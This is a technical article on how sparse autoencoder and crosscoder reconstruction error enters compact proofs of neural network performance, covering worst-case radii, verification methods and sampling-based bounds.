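# Sparse autoencoder reconstruction error as a term in proofs about neural networks

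## What the error term is and why a proof must carry it

A neural network computes in layers. At each layer, and in a language model at each position in the text, it holds a vector called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use these activations and the network's weights to work out what algorithm a trained network runs. Single entries of an activation are poor units of analysis because one entry usually plays a part in many unrelated computations. To get around this problem, researchers train an auxiliary model called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation as a short weighted sum of directions from a large fixed dictionary. These directions are called features, and many of them match something a person can name, such as a topic or a part of speech.

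A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs a network's activations exactly. The reconstruction error is mostly a nuisance when exploring the network, but a proof about the network must include it. Without the error term, the proof would apply to a different network, in which the reconstructions replace the original activations.

### The identity

Write $a$ for an activation with $n$ entries. In the standard form, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out, an encoder computes how strongly each feature is active and a decoder turns those strengths back into an approximate activation:

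$$u = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,u + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The vector $u$ has many more entries than $a$, nearly all of them zero on any given input, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training penalizes two things at once, a poor reconstruction and a large amount of feature activity. These pull against each other, so the trained SAE leaves a residual $e = a - \hat a$, and

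$$a = W_{\text{dec}}\,u + b_{\text{dec}} + e.$$

This equation holds exactly for every activation, however good or bad the SAE, because it defines $e$. It is informative only with a further claim about $e$, usually that its norm $\|e\|$ is at most some number $\varepsilon$, called the error radius. The norm of a vector is its ordinary length, so $(3,4)$ has norm 5.

A small example shows what goes wrong without $e$. Suppose activations have two entries, $a_1$ and $a_2$, the dictionary has a single feature along $(1,0)$ with strength $\max(a_1, 0)$, and the next layer computes $y = a_1 - 20a_2$.

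- On reconstructions: $\hat a = (u, 0)$ with $u \ge 0$, so $y = u \ge 0$ for every input.
- In the real network: $a = (3,\,0.2)$ gives $u = 3$, $e = (0,\,0.2)$ and $y = 3 - 4 = -1$.

The proof in the first line is valid, but its conclusion is false for the real network. The SAE does well by the usual measure, capturing 99.6% of this activation's squared length, but the missing 0.4% lies along the direction that the next layer multiplies by twenty. Squared reconstruction error weights all directions equally, so it doesn't reflect how much later layers amplify each one.

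Putting $e$ back makes the argument valid but weakens the bound. If $\|e\| \le \varepsilon$, then $y \ge u - \sqrt{401}\,\varepsilon$, which gives $y \ge -1.005$ for $u = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. This holds for the real network but doesn't show whether $y$ is positive. With this $\varepsilon$, the bound proves that $y$ is positive only on inputs where the feature is stronger than about 4.

The factor $\sqrt{401} \approx 20.02$ is a Lipschitz constant of a function $f$, meaning a number $K$ such that $\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le K\,\|x - x'\|$ for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$. For example, $f(x) = 3x$ has $K = 3$. Some functions have such a constant only over a limited region: $x^2$ has $K = 2R$ between $-R$ and $R$, but no finite constant over the whole line. Lipschitz constants turn a bound on the size of $e$ at one layer into a bound on its effect in later layers.

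### Adding the residual back, or bounding it

Many interpretability papers include error terms, but most use them for a different purpose than a proof does. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to find the small set of features that cause a given behavior. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the method to Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, and keeps an explicit $e$. The experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt, records $a$, encodes and decodes it, and subtracts the result from $a$ to get $e$. The experimenter then replaces the activation with the decoded features plus this fixed $e$, which by the identity above leaves the model's output exactly unchanged. If the experimenter now switches a feature off, the change in the output comes from that intervention and not from the SAE's imprecision.

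Measuring $e$ on each prompt is the right approach for a causal experiment. It doesn't help in a proof about many inputs, because $e$ changes with the prompt and the only way to get it is to run the network on that prompt, which already gives the output.

A proof instead replaces the error vector $e$ with a set that contains it. If $\|e\| \le \varepsilon$, the true activation lies in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the reconstruction $\hat a$, so whatever holds for every point in the ball holds for the true activation. One calculation can then cover every input whose activation lies in the ball, but it must also cover points that no input produces.

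Somebody still has to show that the ball is large enough. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which outlines a proof scheme built on a relative of the SAE, does this at the network's input. For each input $x$ in the dataset it supposes a feature vector $u$ with

$$\|x - W^0_{\text{dec}}\,u\| < \varepsilon^{(0)},$$

where $W^0_{\text{dec}}$ decodes the features to the input layer. In practice an encoder produces $u$, but the proof makes no use of that fact. Recording the encoder's computation would be expensive and checking the distance is cheap, so the scheme treats $u$ as something handed over and checks only the distance. This is legitimate because the identity holds for any $u$ whatever. A badly chosen $u$ makes $\varepsilon^{(0)}$ larger and the final bound worse, and it cannot make the theorem false.

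### The theorem at stake

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, started the line of work to which that scheme belongs. Their theorems all have the form

$$\bar s := \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal D}\big[f(l, \mathcal M(t))\big] \ \ge\ b.$$

$\mathcal M$ is one particular trained network, $t$ an input, $l$ its correct label, $\mathcal D$ a probability distribution over such pairs, and $f$ a score. If $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then $\bar s$ is the network's accuracy and $b$ is an accuracy that the proof guarantees. For a quantity such as loss, where smaller is better, the inequality turns round and the aim is an upper bound, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, note. *Interactions between crosscoder features* writes its template that way. (One line of its appendix has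 the inequality for the output error pointing in the opposite direction, which looks like a slip, since the derivation that follows bounds the error from above.)

According to Gross and colleagues, most earlier work on formally verifying networks aimed at local robustness, which means proving that the network gives the same answer for every $x$ with $\|x - x_0\| \le \delta$, where $x_0$ is a fixed input and $\delta$ a fixed radius. Such a proof for one photograph of a stop sign covers only that photograph and its near copies, and it does not require the answer at $x_0$ to be correct. The template above covers the whole of $\mathcal D$, but only on average, so $b = 0.99$ allows any behavior on the remaining 1% of cases.

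In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an interview with the first author of the 2024 paper, Filan argued that an overall accuracy rate is of little use to someone who fears rare and very bad failures. Gross answered that the proofs divide the inputs into cases, bound the worst outcome within each case, and only then combine the cases using the weights in $\mathcal D$. The same strategy therefore also yields a theorem that puts heavy weight on some dangerous region, or a theorem that no bad input exists. He added that the bounds might be much worse. His answer seems fair about the form of the theorem, but it leaves open whether the bound would still be useful after the weights change.

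Both kinds of claim also appear in a proof that uses features. What the later layers can do to any point within $\varepsilon$ of $\hat a$ is a local robustness question about a decoded activation at an inner layer. Gross says in the interview that part of the work is still the old method of propagating a small ball through the network.

### Length against tightness

A theorem of this form is easy to prove if the proof can be any length. Gross and colleagues build each proof from two parts: a program $C$ that takes the network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument $Q$ that, for any weights, this number is at most the true expected score $\bar s$. The complete proof is $Q$ together with a record of running $C$ on the network, and $b$ is the number $C$ returned. The weights alone take up far more space than any reasonable $Q$, so in practice the length of the proof is the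 compute needed to run $C$. The paper measures this both in floating-point operations and by how it grows with the size of the model and its input. Tightness is the ratio $b/\bar s$.

At one extreme, $C$ runs the network on every input and averages the scores. This brute-force proof gives $b = \bar s$, the best possible bound, but requires the most computation. With a vocabulary of 64 tokens, there are about 16.8 million sequences of length four, which a computer can easily run through a toy transformer, but $2^{120}$ sequences of length twenty, which is too many for any computer. At the other extreme, the empty proof does no computation and concludes that accuracy is at least 0%.

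A proof can trade computation for a better bound without any understanding of the network. As Gross explained to Filan, running the network on half of the inputs, picked from those it gets right, and counting the rest as failures guarantees 50% accuracy for half the computation. Checking other fractions of the inputs works the same way, so the bound rises in a straight line with computation. A compact proof has to beat this line, with a better bound for the same computation or the same bound for less computation. It can do so only by exploiting structure in the network that lets one calculation replace many runs. An SAE is one candidate for a description of that structure, and its reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ is part of what loosens a bound that uses it.

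The length of a proof here means the work needed to check it, excluding the work of finding it. It therefore doesn't include training the SAE or searching for a good $u$, just as it doesn't include the months a researcher spent studying the network. It does include the feature vectors, one for each token of the dataset, because they are part of the proof and the checker has to read them.

Such a bound can fail in two different ways. A bound is sound if it holds in every case the theorem covers. Suppose the largest residual among 10,000 sampled activations has norm 0.19. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.19$ for all inputs is then unsound, because the next activation may have a residual of norm 0.2, as in the example above. Rounding is a less serious threat to soundness. The argument $Q$ concerns real numbers, but computers run both the network and $C$ in floating-point arithmetic. Accounting for this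 difference would mean subtracting two more small error terms from $b$. Gross and colleagues write down these terms and expect existing methods to handle them, but leave that to future work.

A vacuous bound is true but useless, like a guarantee that accuracy is at least 0%. It is easy to make a bound sound by making $\varepsilon$ enormous, but the bound is then vacuous. The difficulty is finding a sound bound that is not vacuous.

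Gross and colleagues use the term pessimal ablation for how a sound proof treats the unexplained part of a network. Ablating a component means overwriting its value and measuring the effect on performance. Interpretability researchers commonly overwrite with zero or an average. A pessimal ablation uses whichever value harms performance most, among those the component takes on the possible inputs. Performance with the true value is therefore at least as good. In the two-entry example, zero ablation of $e$ gives $y = 3$. The worst $e$ in the ball of radius 0.2 is about $(-0.01,\,0.2)$ and gives $y = -1.005$. The true residual was almost that bad, but only because the example was constructed that way. Had it been $(0,\,-0.2)$, the network would have produced $y = 7$ and the proof's lower bound would still have been $-1.005$. Taking the worst over a ball is also harsher than the definition requires,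 since the ball contains vectors that are not the residual of any input.

### One feature vector for all layers

An ordinary SAE covers one layer. A proof about the whole network could use a separate SAE for each, but it would then have a different feature vector at every layer and would need some account of how each one gives rise to the next. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a variant that removes this particular problem. A crosscoder computes a single $u$ from the activations $a^l$ of many layers $l$ together and reconstructs each layer from that same $u$ with its own decoder:

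$$u = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\,a^l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^l = W^l_{\text{dec}}\,u + b^l_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each layer now has its own residual, $e^l = a^l - \hat a^l$, and the training loss is the sum of their squared norms plus a sparsity penalty. A feature counts as the same across layers if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction changes from one layer to the next. Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical circuit in which two features combine into a third and all three persist for several layers. Separate SAEs would list 13 features for this circuit, while an ideal crosscoder would list three. In their experiments on an 18-layer model, the crosscoder needed roughly twice the training computation of separate SAEs to reach the same loss. This extra computation does not count against a proof, because training is part of finding the proof.

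The formula is for an acausal crosscoder, which is the kind that *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses, with the decoder biases $b^l_{\text{dec}}$ set to zero. Causal variants restrict a feature to reconstructing the layers at or after the one it reads from, but an acausal crosscoder reads every layer it reconstructs, so computing $u$ from scratch takes a complete run of the network. A compact proof is meant to avoid that computation, which is a strong reason for the scheme to take $u$ as given and check it only at the input.

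With one $u$ in hand, the loss on an input with correct output $y$ splits in two. Measuring loss as the distance from the last layer's activation $a^N$ to $y$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|a^N - y\| \ \le\ \|a^N - W^N_{\text{dec}}\,u\| + \|W^N_{\text{dec}}\,u - y\|.$$

The first term is the norm of the residual at the last layer. Measuring it directly would mean running the network, so the proof has to derive a bound on it from $\varepsilon^{(0)}$, one layer at a time. The second term is the loss the network would have if the crosscoder were perfect, and the checker computes it from $u$ without running the layers in between.

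## Bounding the residual for every possible input

The crosscoder scheme assumes an error radius $\varepsilon^{(0)}$ that holds for every input in a dataset. A stronger theorem would also cover inputs outside the dataset. This would require an upper bound on $\|e\|$, and whether one exists depends on which activations count as possible.

### Which activations to cover

Suppose the bound must hold for every vector with $n$ entries, and the SAE has no biases and uses a ReLU or TopK encoder. TopK keeps the $k$ largest feature strengths and sets the rest to zero. With either encoder, multiplying the activation by a positive constant multiplies the feature strengths, the reconstruction and the residual by the same constant. Scaling a single activation with a nonzero residual therefore gives residuals of any size, so no finite radius exists unless the SAE reconstructs every vector perfectly. Biases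 rarely change this, because they become negligible as the activation grows.

A bound on the norm of the activation removes this problem. Transformers normalize activations before each attention or MLP block. The output of a standard normalization layer, before learned scaling, has norm at most $\sqrt n$ in $n$ dimensions, or about 27.7 for $n = 768$. The crosscoder in *Interactions between crosscoder features* reads a small story-writing model at 17 points, eight of which are just after such a layer. If activations have norm at most $R$, the residual of an SAE without biases lies within radius $\rho R$, where $\rho$ is the largest residual norm for any unit vector. This radius is finite but may not be useful. If $\rho = 1$, the guarantee is no better than for an SAE that always outputs zero.

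A proof needs to cover only the activations that some token sequence can produce. With a finite vocabulary and a finite context length, there are finitely many of these, so a largest residual exists. Finding it means running the network on every sequence, which is the brute-force proof again. The practical alternative is to bound the residual over a simple shape, such as a box, that contains all the reachable activations. This bound is looser because the box also contains vectors that no token sequence produces.

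### Small cases in the plane

Suppose activations have two entries and the SAE's dictionary holds unit features along $+x$ and $+y$. Its ReLU encoder uses the same two directions, with no biases. The SAE returns every activation in the upper right quadrant unchanged. At $(-1, 0)$, both feature strengths are zero, so the reconstruction is 0 and the residual's norm is 100% of the activation's norm.

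Adding features along $-x$ and $-y$ fixes this completely, since $\text{ReLU}(a_1) - \text{ReLU}(-a_1) = a_1$. Trained SAEs often contain such pairs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites earlier work that found many features together with their near opposites, and criticizes this pairing for halving the dictionary's capacity. In $n$ dimensions, the same construction uses $2n$ features and leaves no residual for any vector, so a worst-case radius of zero is easy to achieve without a limit on sparsity. But a typical activation then has $n$ active features, which is not sparse.

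Now suppose the encoder keeps only one feature (TopK with $k = 1$). At $(1,1)$ the two strengths tie, and whichever feature the encoder keeps, the residual has norm 1, about 71% of the activation's norm of $\sqrt 2$. The reconstruction also jumps there. It is $(1.01, 0)$ for the activation $(1.01, 1)$ and $(0, 1.01)$ for $(1, 1.01)$, so moving the activation by 0.014 moves the reconstruction by 1.43. Adding features reduces the worst-case residual slowly. With $m$ unit features spread evenly around the circle, the worst activation lies halfway between two neighbors, and its residual is $\sin(\pi/m)$ times its length, which is 71% for four features, 38% for eight and 20% for sixteen.

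The residual sometimes comes from the encoder rather than the dictionary. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three unit features at 120° to each other, whose strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce an activation of about $(0.17, 0.3)$. The encoder returns the strengths $(0.3, 0, 0)$, which the paper uses to show features vanishing, and the reconstruction is $(0, 0.3)$. The residual's norm is half the activation's. Checking each region in which the same features stay active shows that no activation in the plane has a larger residual relative to its norm, so $\rho = 0.5$. Yet the strengths $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$ reconstruct this activation exactly, and every other vector in the plane also has an exact code with at most two active features.

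A proof may use any $u$, so it could use these better codes. Nelson and colleagues point out that finding the best $k$-sparse code for a fixed dictionary is NP-hard, and that the nearly linear encoders of SAEs are probably too simple to learn to do this. For a dataset, a slow search could replace the encoder without lengthening the proof. For inputs not listed in advance, $u$ can't be supplied directly, so the theorem needs a rule that produces it, and the encoder is the obvious candidate.

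### Limits for an ideal dictionary

Sparsity forces a residual even with the best possible codes. If at most $k$ features are active and there are no biases, every reconstruction lies in one of finitely many $k$-dimensional subspaces, one for each choice of $k$ features. For $k < n$ these subspaces leave gaps, which are very large in high dimensions.

One SAE for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has 24,576 features in 768 dimensions. If 32 features can be active in a dictionary of this size, there are about $10^{105}$ ways to choose them. For each choice, at most about one direction in $10^{111}$ is close enough to the subspace spanned by those features to leave a residual of 65% or less of the vector's norm. So for any dictionary of this size, fewer than one direction in a million has a residual that small. A radius that covers all vectors up to some norm must therefore be at least 65% of that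 norm.

SAEs reconstruct the activations of real text much better than this, so those activations must occupy a very small part of the space. In the extreme case, all activations lie on a single line, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs with $k \ge 2$ then have zero residual. Two features tilted to opposite sides of the line can add up to a vector along it, at any tilt less than a right angle. A zero residual is therefore not evidence that the SAE has the right features, but a proof about performance needs only a small residual.

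Most of the theory concerns the average residual and assumes that an activation is a sum of sparse "ground-truth" features that outnumber its entries. Cui and colleagues prove that an optimal SAE fully recovers these features in the limit where each is almost always absent. Nearly every input then has at most one active feature, so features rarely interfere with each other. Inputs with two interfering features are still possible, however, so a worst-case radius has to cover them.

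Cui and colleagues also state that, for certain regular arrangements of the ground-truth features, using those features as the dictionary minimizes the reconstruction loss at any level of sparsity. This cannot be right as stated, because their theorem allows the SAE to have spare features and their loss has no sparsity penalty. In the three-feature example, an SAE with four features can therefore use $\pm x$ and $\pm y$ to reach a loss of exactly zero.

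In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) replace the true loss of SAEs and crosscoders with one that counts only inputs with a single active feature. They show that this simplified loss is zero exactly when the model reconstructs each ground-truth direction perfectly. If there are $N$ ground-truth features, each absent with probability at least $S$, and $1 - S \le 1/N$, the two losses differ by at most $N^2 C (1-S)^2$, where $C$ is the largest squared error on any input. Since $C$ is the square of a worst-case error radius, the theorem assumes that this radius is finite.

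There is also a limit on how much a network can store. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) analyzes a toy network that compresses $N$ sparse features into $d$ numbers and reads them back through the function $t^q$, with $q$ odd. Once $N$ exceeds $d^q$, the share of squared length that the network can recover is at most a constant times $d^q/N$. When $N$ is far larger than $d^q$, the network loses nearly everything on average, and the worst case is at least as bad. This network has a narrow middle layer, whereas an SAE has a wide one, and the result concerns recovery of the features, not of the activation that holds them.

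### Computing a radius

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK share a property that Tang and colleagues use throughout: each either passes a feature's pre-activation (the encoder's output before $\sigma$) on unchanged or sets it to zero. While the same set $S$ of features stays active, the residual is therefore an affine function of the activation,

$$e = \big(I - W_{\text{dec},S}\,W_{\text{enc},S}\big)\,a \;-\; W_{\text{dec},S}\,b_{\text{enc},S} \;-\; b_{\text{dec}},$$

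where the subscript $S$ keeps only the active features. The norm of an affine function over a region with flat sides is largest at a corner. One could in principle visit every region and check its corners, but $m$ features allow up to $2^m$ active sets. Verifiers use cheaper methods that cover many regions at once.

We can compare the methods on the four-feature dictionary $\pm x, \pm y$, whose residual is zero everywhere. Let each entry of the activation range over $[-1, 1]$ and consider the first entry of $e$.

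- Interval arithmetic bounds each quantity separately. Both $\text{ReLU}(a_1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-a_1)$ lie in $[0,1]$, so their difference lies in $[-1,1]$ and $e_1$ lies in $[-2,2]$.
- A linear relaxation encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines, here $a_1/2$ and $a_1/2 + 1/2$. The sloping parts combine to $a_1$ and cancel, which leaves $e_1$ in $[-1/2, 1/2]$.
- An exact mixed-integer search treats "is this feature active?" as a yes-or-no variable. It splits the problem at $a_1 = 0$ and finds $e_1 = 0$.

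The time an exact search takes can double with every feature that is active on only part of the region. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, counted active features for an SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2. An average of 74 of its 24,576 features were active on a single input, but 8,433 were active somewhere in the small box of activations around it. With thousands of yes-or-no variables, the search is not guaranteed to finish.

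Ladner and Althoff use linear relaxations instead, in what they describe as the first formal verification framework for such models. When the inputs form a box, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each pre-activation, which determines the two lines that enclose each feature. The verifier combines the slopes of these lines with the encoder and decoder into one $n \times n$ matrix and subtracts it from the identity, so it never has to represent a set in the $m$-dimensional feature space. This takes time proportional to $n^2 m$ and memory proportional to $nm$, compared with $nm^2$ and $m^2$ for the direct method, so doubling the dictionary size doubles the time instead of quadrupling it. The median run took about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

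This bound applies to the largest entry of $e$, which is easier to bound than the Euclidean norm because each entry is a linear objective. Converting it to the Euclidean radius used in the previous section can loosen it by a factor of $\sqrt n$.

*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) describes a similar reduction for variational autoencoders, whose encoders produce random codes. The method picks a set that contains the code with a chosen probability, then uses an ordinary verifier to bound the decoder's error over that set. An SAE's encoder is deterministic, so its certificates don't need this probability.

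### Encoders that jump

A ReLU is continuous, so its relaxation improves as the region shrinks. Over pre-activations from $-r$ to $r$, the two enclosing lines are $r/2$ apart. JumpReLU passes a pre-activation on only if it exceeds a learned threshold $\theta$, and its output jumps from 0 to $\theta$ there. Over any range that contains $\theta$ in its interior, however short, the enclosing lines must be at least $\theta$ apart. Cutting the region into smaller boxes removes this error only if a cut falls exactly on the threshold, and making that cut for every feature amounts to the exact search. Ladner and Althoff observed that thresholds in the SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B seem to rise with depth. They blame the jumps for the wide gap on the Gemma models between the residuals they could certify and those found by attacks.

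With TopK, whether one feature stays active depends on all the others. In the planar example with $k = 1$, the true residual for inputs in a tiny box around $(1,1)$ is close to $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$. Bounding each entry separately allows anything from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, but a residual of $(1,1)$ would require neither feature to be active, which never happens. The resulting radius is 100% of the activation's norm, while the true figure is 71%.

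To limit this loss, Ladner and Althoff bound the cut-off, the $K$-th largest pre-activation, between the $K$-th largest lower end and the $K$-th largest upper end of the features' ranges. Features whose whole range lies above this interval are always kept, those below it are always dropped, and the rest are undecided. If $A$ features are always kept, exactly $K - A$ of the undecided ones are also kept on any given input. For each entry of the output, the verifier adds up only the $K - A$ most extreme contributions from the undecided features. Because it selects these features separately for each entry, the total can still combine selections that no single activation produces.

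They tested this on an SAE for Llama 3.2 1B with 131,072 features and $K = 32$. At layer 1, replacing a single word with a synonym left 5,336 features undecided, and the median certified bound was 0.225, about four times the residual that an attack found. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, all but 35 features were undecided, and the certified bound rose to 1.935, about ten times the attack's result. It is somewhat surprising that the verifier can still certify a bound after establishing so little about which features are active.

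### Certified radii in language models

These certificates do not cover every possible input. For each of 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, Ladner and Althoff ran several paraphrases through the model, recorded the activation at one chosen word, and took the smallest box containing those activations. The certificate holds for every vector in the box, and they used the proof assistant Lean to check the steps they added to the existing verifier. But nobody has proved that the box contains the activations of paraphrases they did not run. To prove that, the verifier would have to follow the input set through all the earlier layers, and it does not yet scale to the full model.

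For GPT-2, the verifier certified that no entry of the SAE's residual at layer 1 exceeds 1 on a typical sentence. The bounds grow with depth. Looseness in the verifier can't fully explain this, because a gradient-based search for activations with large residuals inside the same boxes also found larger residuals in later layers. The search could pick any vector in the box, so it doesn't show that a real sentence produces residuals that large.

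They also put a box of the same half-width around each sentence's layer 6 activation, which shows how quickly the guarantee weakens. The entries below are median certified bounds on the largest entry of the residual. They fine-tuned the "attack-trained" SAE on bad activations found by the search, and the "verification-trained" SAE with a penalty on the size of the verifier's enclosure.

| Half-width of the box | Original SAE | Attack-trained | Verification-trained |
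|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 174 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

For the original SAE, a box ten times as wide gives a bound 29 times as large. The bottom row depends on the search procedure as much as on the SAE, because the search starts at 100 and doubles until the verifier succeeds, which took nine doublings to reach 51,200. Still, a half-width of 0.5 is not extreme, since the boxes built from paraphrases have a median radius of 0.69 in their widest direction.

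Verification training tightens the certified bound for wide boxes but loosens it for narrow ones. Ladner and Althoff say that it slightly worsens reconstruction of the unperturbed sentence, but the bound nearly triples at a half-width of 0.01, which suggests a larger loss. A proof that divides its inputs into many tiny regions would do better with the original SAE. On the paraphrase boxes, verification training cut the median bound by about 90%, to roughly 50, and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14. A bound of 50 on each entry of the residual still allows a Euclidean norm of nearly 1,400 in 768 dimensions, and the per-entry bound was above 800 for a quarter of the sentences.

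The same search can target the features themselves. For the GPT-2 SAE, it changed which 20 features were strongest. In the worst layer, the overlap with the original set (shared features divided by all features in either set) fell to 0.27 within the one-synonym boxes and to 0.05 within the boxes from full rephrasings. This is a serious problem for someone who monitors a model by reading its features, but a proof can still work with a different set of features if the residual stays small.

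### Enumerating the embedding layer

The methods above are unnecessary at the network's input, where the activation depends only on the token and, in some models, its position. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, or about 51 million combinations. A computer can encode and decode every combination and record the largest residual. This gives an exact radius that holds for every text the model can read.

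This works for an SAE that reads only the embedding. A crosscoder's $u$ also depends on the later layers, and through them on the preceding text, so a table with one entry per token cannot supply $\varepsilon^{(0)}$. Fixing a single code for each token would keep the universal radius, but the code would then lack the information about the preceding text that the decoders for the later layers need.

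## Bounding the residual on a distribution of inputs

Past the embedding layer, worst-case methods have not produced a radius that covers every input and is still small enough to use. A weaker claim may be enough, because the theorems of Gross and colleagues concern average performance on a distribution $\mathcal D$ and can hold even if the residual is large on inputs that $\mathcal D$ almost never produces. One can check every item of a finite dataset, infer a radius from a random sample, bound the average residual, or bound the network's loss using a copy of the network that runs on SAE reconstructions, and each method supports a different theorem.

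### Checking every item

With a finite dataset, the theorem can be deterministic. The checker measures the residual on every item, and the largest value is an error radius for that dataset. This requires no probability and no assumption about where the items came from. But the radius doesn't apply to any input outside the dataset, even one that differs from an item by a single word. *Interactions between crosscoder features* aims for a theorem of this kind, with $\mathcal D$ as the training dataset.

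Exhaustive checking helps a compact proof only at layers near the input. At an inner layer, the checker would have to run the network up to that layer on every input, which at the last layer amounts to the brute-force proof.

The checker can also keep a separate radius for each item. If 1% of the items have residuals ten times larger than the rest, separate radii loosen the bound only for that 1%, whereas a single maximum applies the large radius to every item.

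### Inferring a radius from a sample

Let $p$ be the probability that an input drawn from $\mathcal D$ has a residual larger than $\varepsilon$. If $n$ draws are independent, the chance that none of them exceeds $\varepsilon$ is

$$(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn} \le 0.05 \quad\text{whenever}\quad p \ge \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of $n$ sampled inputs violates the bound, the true violation rate $p$ is below about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. For 10,000 inputs, this limit is 0.03%. The 95% describes the sampling procedure. If $p$ were above the limit, fewer than one sample in twenty would contain no violations. Violations in the sample raise the limit, to about $4.7/n$ for one and $10.5/n$ for five.

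The same limit of $3/n$ holds if one sets $\varepsilon$ to the largest residual in the sample. In the earlier example of 10,000 sampled activations, 0.19 was unsound as a radius for all inputs, but if the draws were independent, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.03% of activations from the same source have a residual above 0.19.

A proof about accuracy can count the uncovered inputs as failures, which lowers the accuracy bound by at most 0.03 percentage points. This doesn't work for a loss with no upper limit, because the loss on a single uncovered input could be arbitrarily large.

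It is easy to mistake activations from the same text for independent samples. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the residuals of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They dropped the first 200 or so positions of each passage, which left about 247,000 activations. If none of the residuals in such a sample exceeded $\varepsilon$, treating the activations as independent would give a failure rate below 0.0012%. With only 300 independent passages, the justified claim is that fewer than 1% of passages contain a violation after the dropped positions.

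The difference matters because SAE residuals are far from random noise. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation predicts between 70% and 95% of the variance in the residual's squared norm. They also found that larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same contexts as smaller ones. A type of text missing from the 300 passages could have large residuals throughout.

Proofs that use sampled radii at several layers need a further correction. The crosscoder in *Interactions between crosscoder features* reads from 17 points in the network. With a separate 95% claim for each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 85%. A union bound corrects for this by dividing the permitted 5% among the 17 claims, which raises the limit at each point from $3/n$ to $5.8/n$. The share of inputs with a violation at any point is then at most 17 times that, or about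 1% for 10,000 inputs. If the same inputs are used at all 17 points, a tighter bound is possible. One chooses all the radii before drawing the sample and counts an input as a violation if it exceeds any of them. If no input in the sample is a violation, the limit is $3/n$ for the whole network.

### From an average to a failure rate

SAE evaluations usually report averages. Markov's inequality turns an average into a bound on failures: a nonnegative quantity can be at least $t$ times its mean on at most a fraction $1/t$ of draws. Applied to the squared norm of the residual, it gives

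$$\Pr\big(\|e\| \ge r\big) \ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|e\|^2}{r^2}.$$

Suppose an SAE leaves 20% of the variance $V$ unexplained, where $V$ is the mean squared distance of an activation from the average activation. To cover 95% of inputs, Markov's inequality needs $r^2 = 0.2V/0.05 = 4V$, so the radius is twice the root-mean-square distance $\sqrt V$. To cover 99%, it is about 4.5 times that distance. Both radii are larger than the root-mean-square residual of an SAE that always returned the average activation, which is $\sqrt V$. The bound can't be tightened without more information about the residuals, because some distributions attain it exactly.

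A proof about average loss can often use the mean of $\|e\|$ without converting it to a radius. If the later layers have Lipschitz constant $K$, the mean change in their output is at most $K$ times the mean of $\|e\|$.

Either way, the proof needs the true mean, and a sample gives only an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference for independent draws from a range of width $C$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true mean exceeds the sample mean by at most

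$$C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 draws and 95% confidence, this margin is 1.2% of $C$. The bound has to include the range $C$ because a sample can miss rare, large residuals. If one input in a million had a residual of ten million, it would add 10 to the true mean, but a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain no such input. $C$ therefore has to come from a worst-case argument, not from the largest value in the sample.

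A radius that is useless on its own can still work well as the range $C$. In 768 dimensions with $\rho = 1$, normalization guarantees a radius of 27.7, and using it as $C$ adds only 0.34 to the sample mean.

### Published reconstruction errors

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the mean squared residual divided by $V$. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that this measure can be misleading. In many language models a few activations are extremely large and point in nearly the same direction, so this direction accounts for most of the variance. SAEs reconstruct it almost perfectly. The table compares the fraction of variance unexplained with the error in all the other directions, for the paper's own SAEs, which were trained on middle layers.

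| Model | Unexplained overall | Unexplained outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.4% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33% |
| DINOv2-base (a vision model) | 1.3% | 34% |

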